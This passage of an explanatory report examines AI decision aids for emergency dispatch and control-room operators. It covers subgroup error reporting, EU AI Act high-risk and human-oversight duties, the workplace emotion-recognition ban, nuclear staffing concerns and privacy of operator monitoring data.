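The results should also be reported separately for different groups of callers. Suppose that 1% of prompts are wrong for 90% of callers and 11% are wrong for the remaining 10%, whose accents the software handles badly. The overall error rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, and anyone who looked only at that figure would miss the problem. A department could test whether the prompts help by randomly hiding some of them, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts. If it worried about withholding ambulances, it could first run the software without showing dispatchers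 the prompts, and compare the prompts with the dispatchers' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, software like Seattle's would fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. Before first using such a system, a public dispatch service must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt, and simple transcription may qualify.

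The list also includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An aid in a power station could qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. A formaldehyde plant is not in any of these sectors, but an aid there could still qualify through product safety law if it is part of machinery or pressure equipment.

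Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

The students who had only heard a warning showed that awareness is a weak safeguard. A provider might claim to meet that part of the article by displaying a notice about automation bias, but the notice would probably change little. Bye asks what would count as fulfilling the requirement, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Results from testing operators and the system together, including cases where the system gives wrong advice, would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a notice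 or a training certificate.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Buyers should confirm which date is in force, but they can write the requirements into the contract either way.

Since 2 February 2025, a separate rule has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This matters for adaptive support because some of the sensors described earlier respond to emotion as well as effort. The Act's recitals do not count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, and cite the detection of tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents as an example. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as face, voice or pulse. The table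 applies these texts to operator sensing.

| What the system estimates | Signals | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Unanswered alarms, screens opened | Outside, because these are not biometric data |
| Fatigue | Eye closure | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Mental workload | Pupil size, EEG | Probably outside, but the texts do not settle it |
| Stress, fear or frustration | Voice, face, skin conductance | Probably inside, unless the purpose is safety |

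The distinction between the last two rows is hard to defend scientifically. A supplier could relabel a "stress" score based on skin conductance as "workload" without changing the sensor or the calculation.

The safety exception is also narrow. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. A system that estimates stress only during an alarm flood, and only to hold back minor messages, would be much easier to justify under the exception than one that records stress throughout the shift for managers. Even where the exception allows emotion recognition, the Act classes it as high-risk.

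### American nuclear guidance and staffing

American nuclear guidance covers adapting to the operator in much less detail. The review by O'Hara and Higgins is a research document and, according to its disclaimer, not regulatory guidance. They found that existing standards recognise adaptive automation as an option, but that few guidelines help designers divide the tasks or work out the details. A plant that wanted an adaptive aid would therefore have to justify many choices, such as thresholds and delays, with its own tests.

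Cost could influence those choices. A 2012 paper that O'Hara and Higgins quote puts labour at well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs, and designers of small reactors hope to save money by automating more and employing fewer people. The NRC has identified reduced staffing as a potential safety issue. If a company uses an aid's good average results to justify a smaller crew, it may remove the colleague who would have noticed a wrong recommendation. Joint tests should therefore use the crew size the plant plans to have.

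### Who may see an operator's data

An aid that adapts to the operator also creates a record of when they were tired, slow or overwhelmed. The aid needs this information for only a few minutes. During an emergency, a supervisor may also need to know that an operator is in difficulty, as in the ladder of interventions described earlier. An employer might want the record for appraisals or discipline, and investigators might want it after an accident.

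If employers use the record for discipline, operators who fear for their jobs may wear the sensor loosely, refuse it or acknowledge alarms quickly without reading them, which would make the estimates less accurate. The discipline could also be unfair, because most overload alerts would be false if overload is as rare as in the earlier example. Heart data can also reveal medical conditions unrelated to the shift.

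European data protection law gives health data special protection, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer. The AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

This problem can arise even when operators wear no sensors. Recordings of emergency calls contain the dispatcher's voice as well as the caller's, so software could use them to estimate the dispatcher's stress. The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) reports that Corti has used residents' calls to train its AI for the fire department, and that the company says it may not use them to train models for other customers. That restriction would not by itself stop the department from analysing its own staff.

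A cautious design would process the raw signals at the operator's console, pass on only the current estimate, and delete both at the end of the shift. The operator could see and correct the estimate, and a supervisor would see it only during an emergency. After an accident, investigators could keep the data under rules like those for cockpit voice recordings, which American law generally bars the accident investigation board from publishing. Deleting everything else would make it harder to find out whether the estimates are accurate, because researchers need long records from real shifts. Operators could volunteer their data for this, as long as their employer never sees who agreed.
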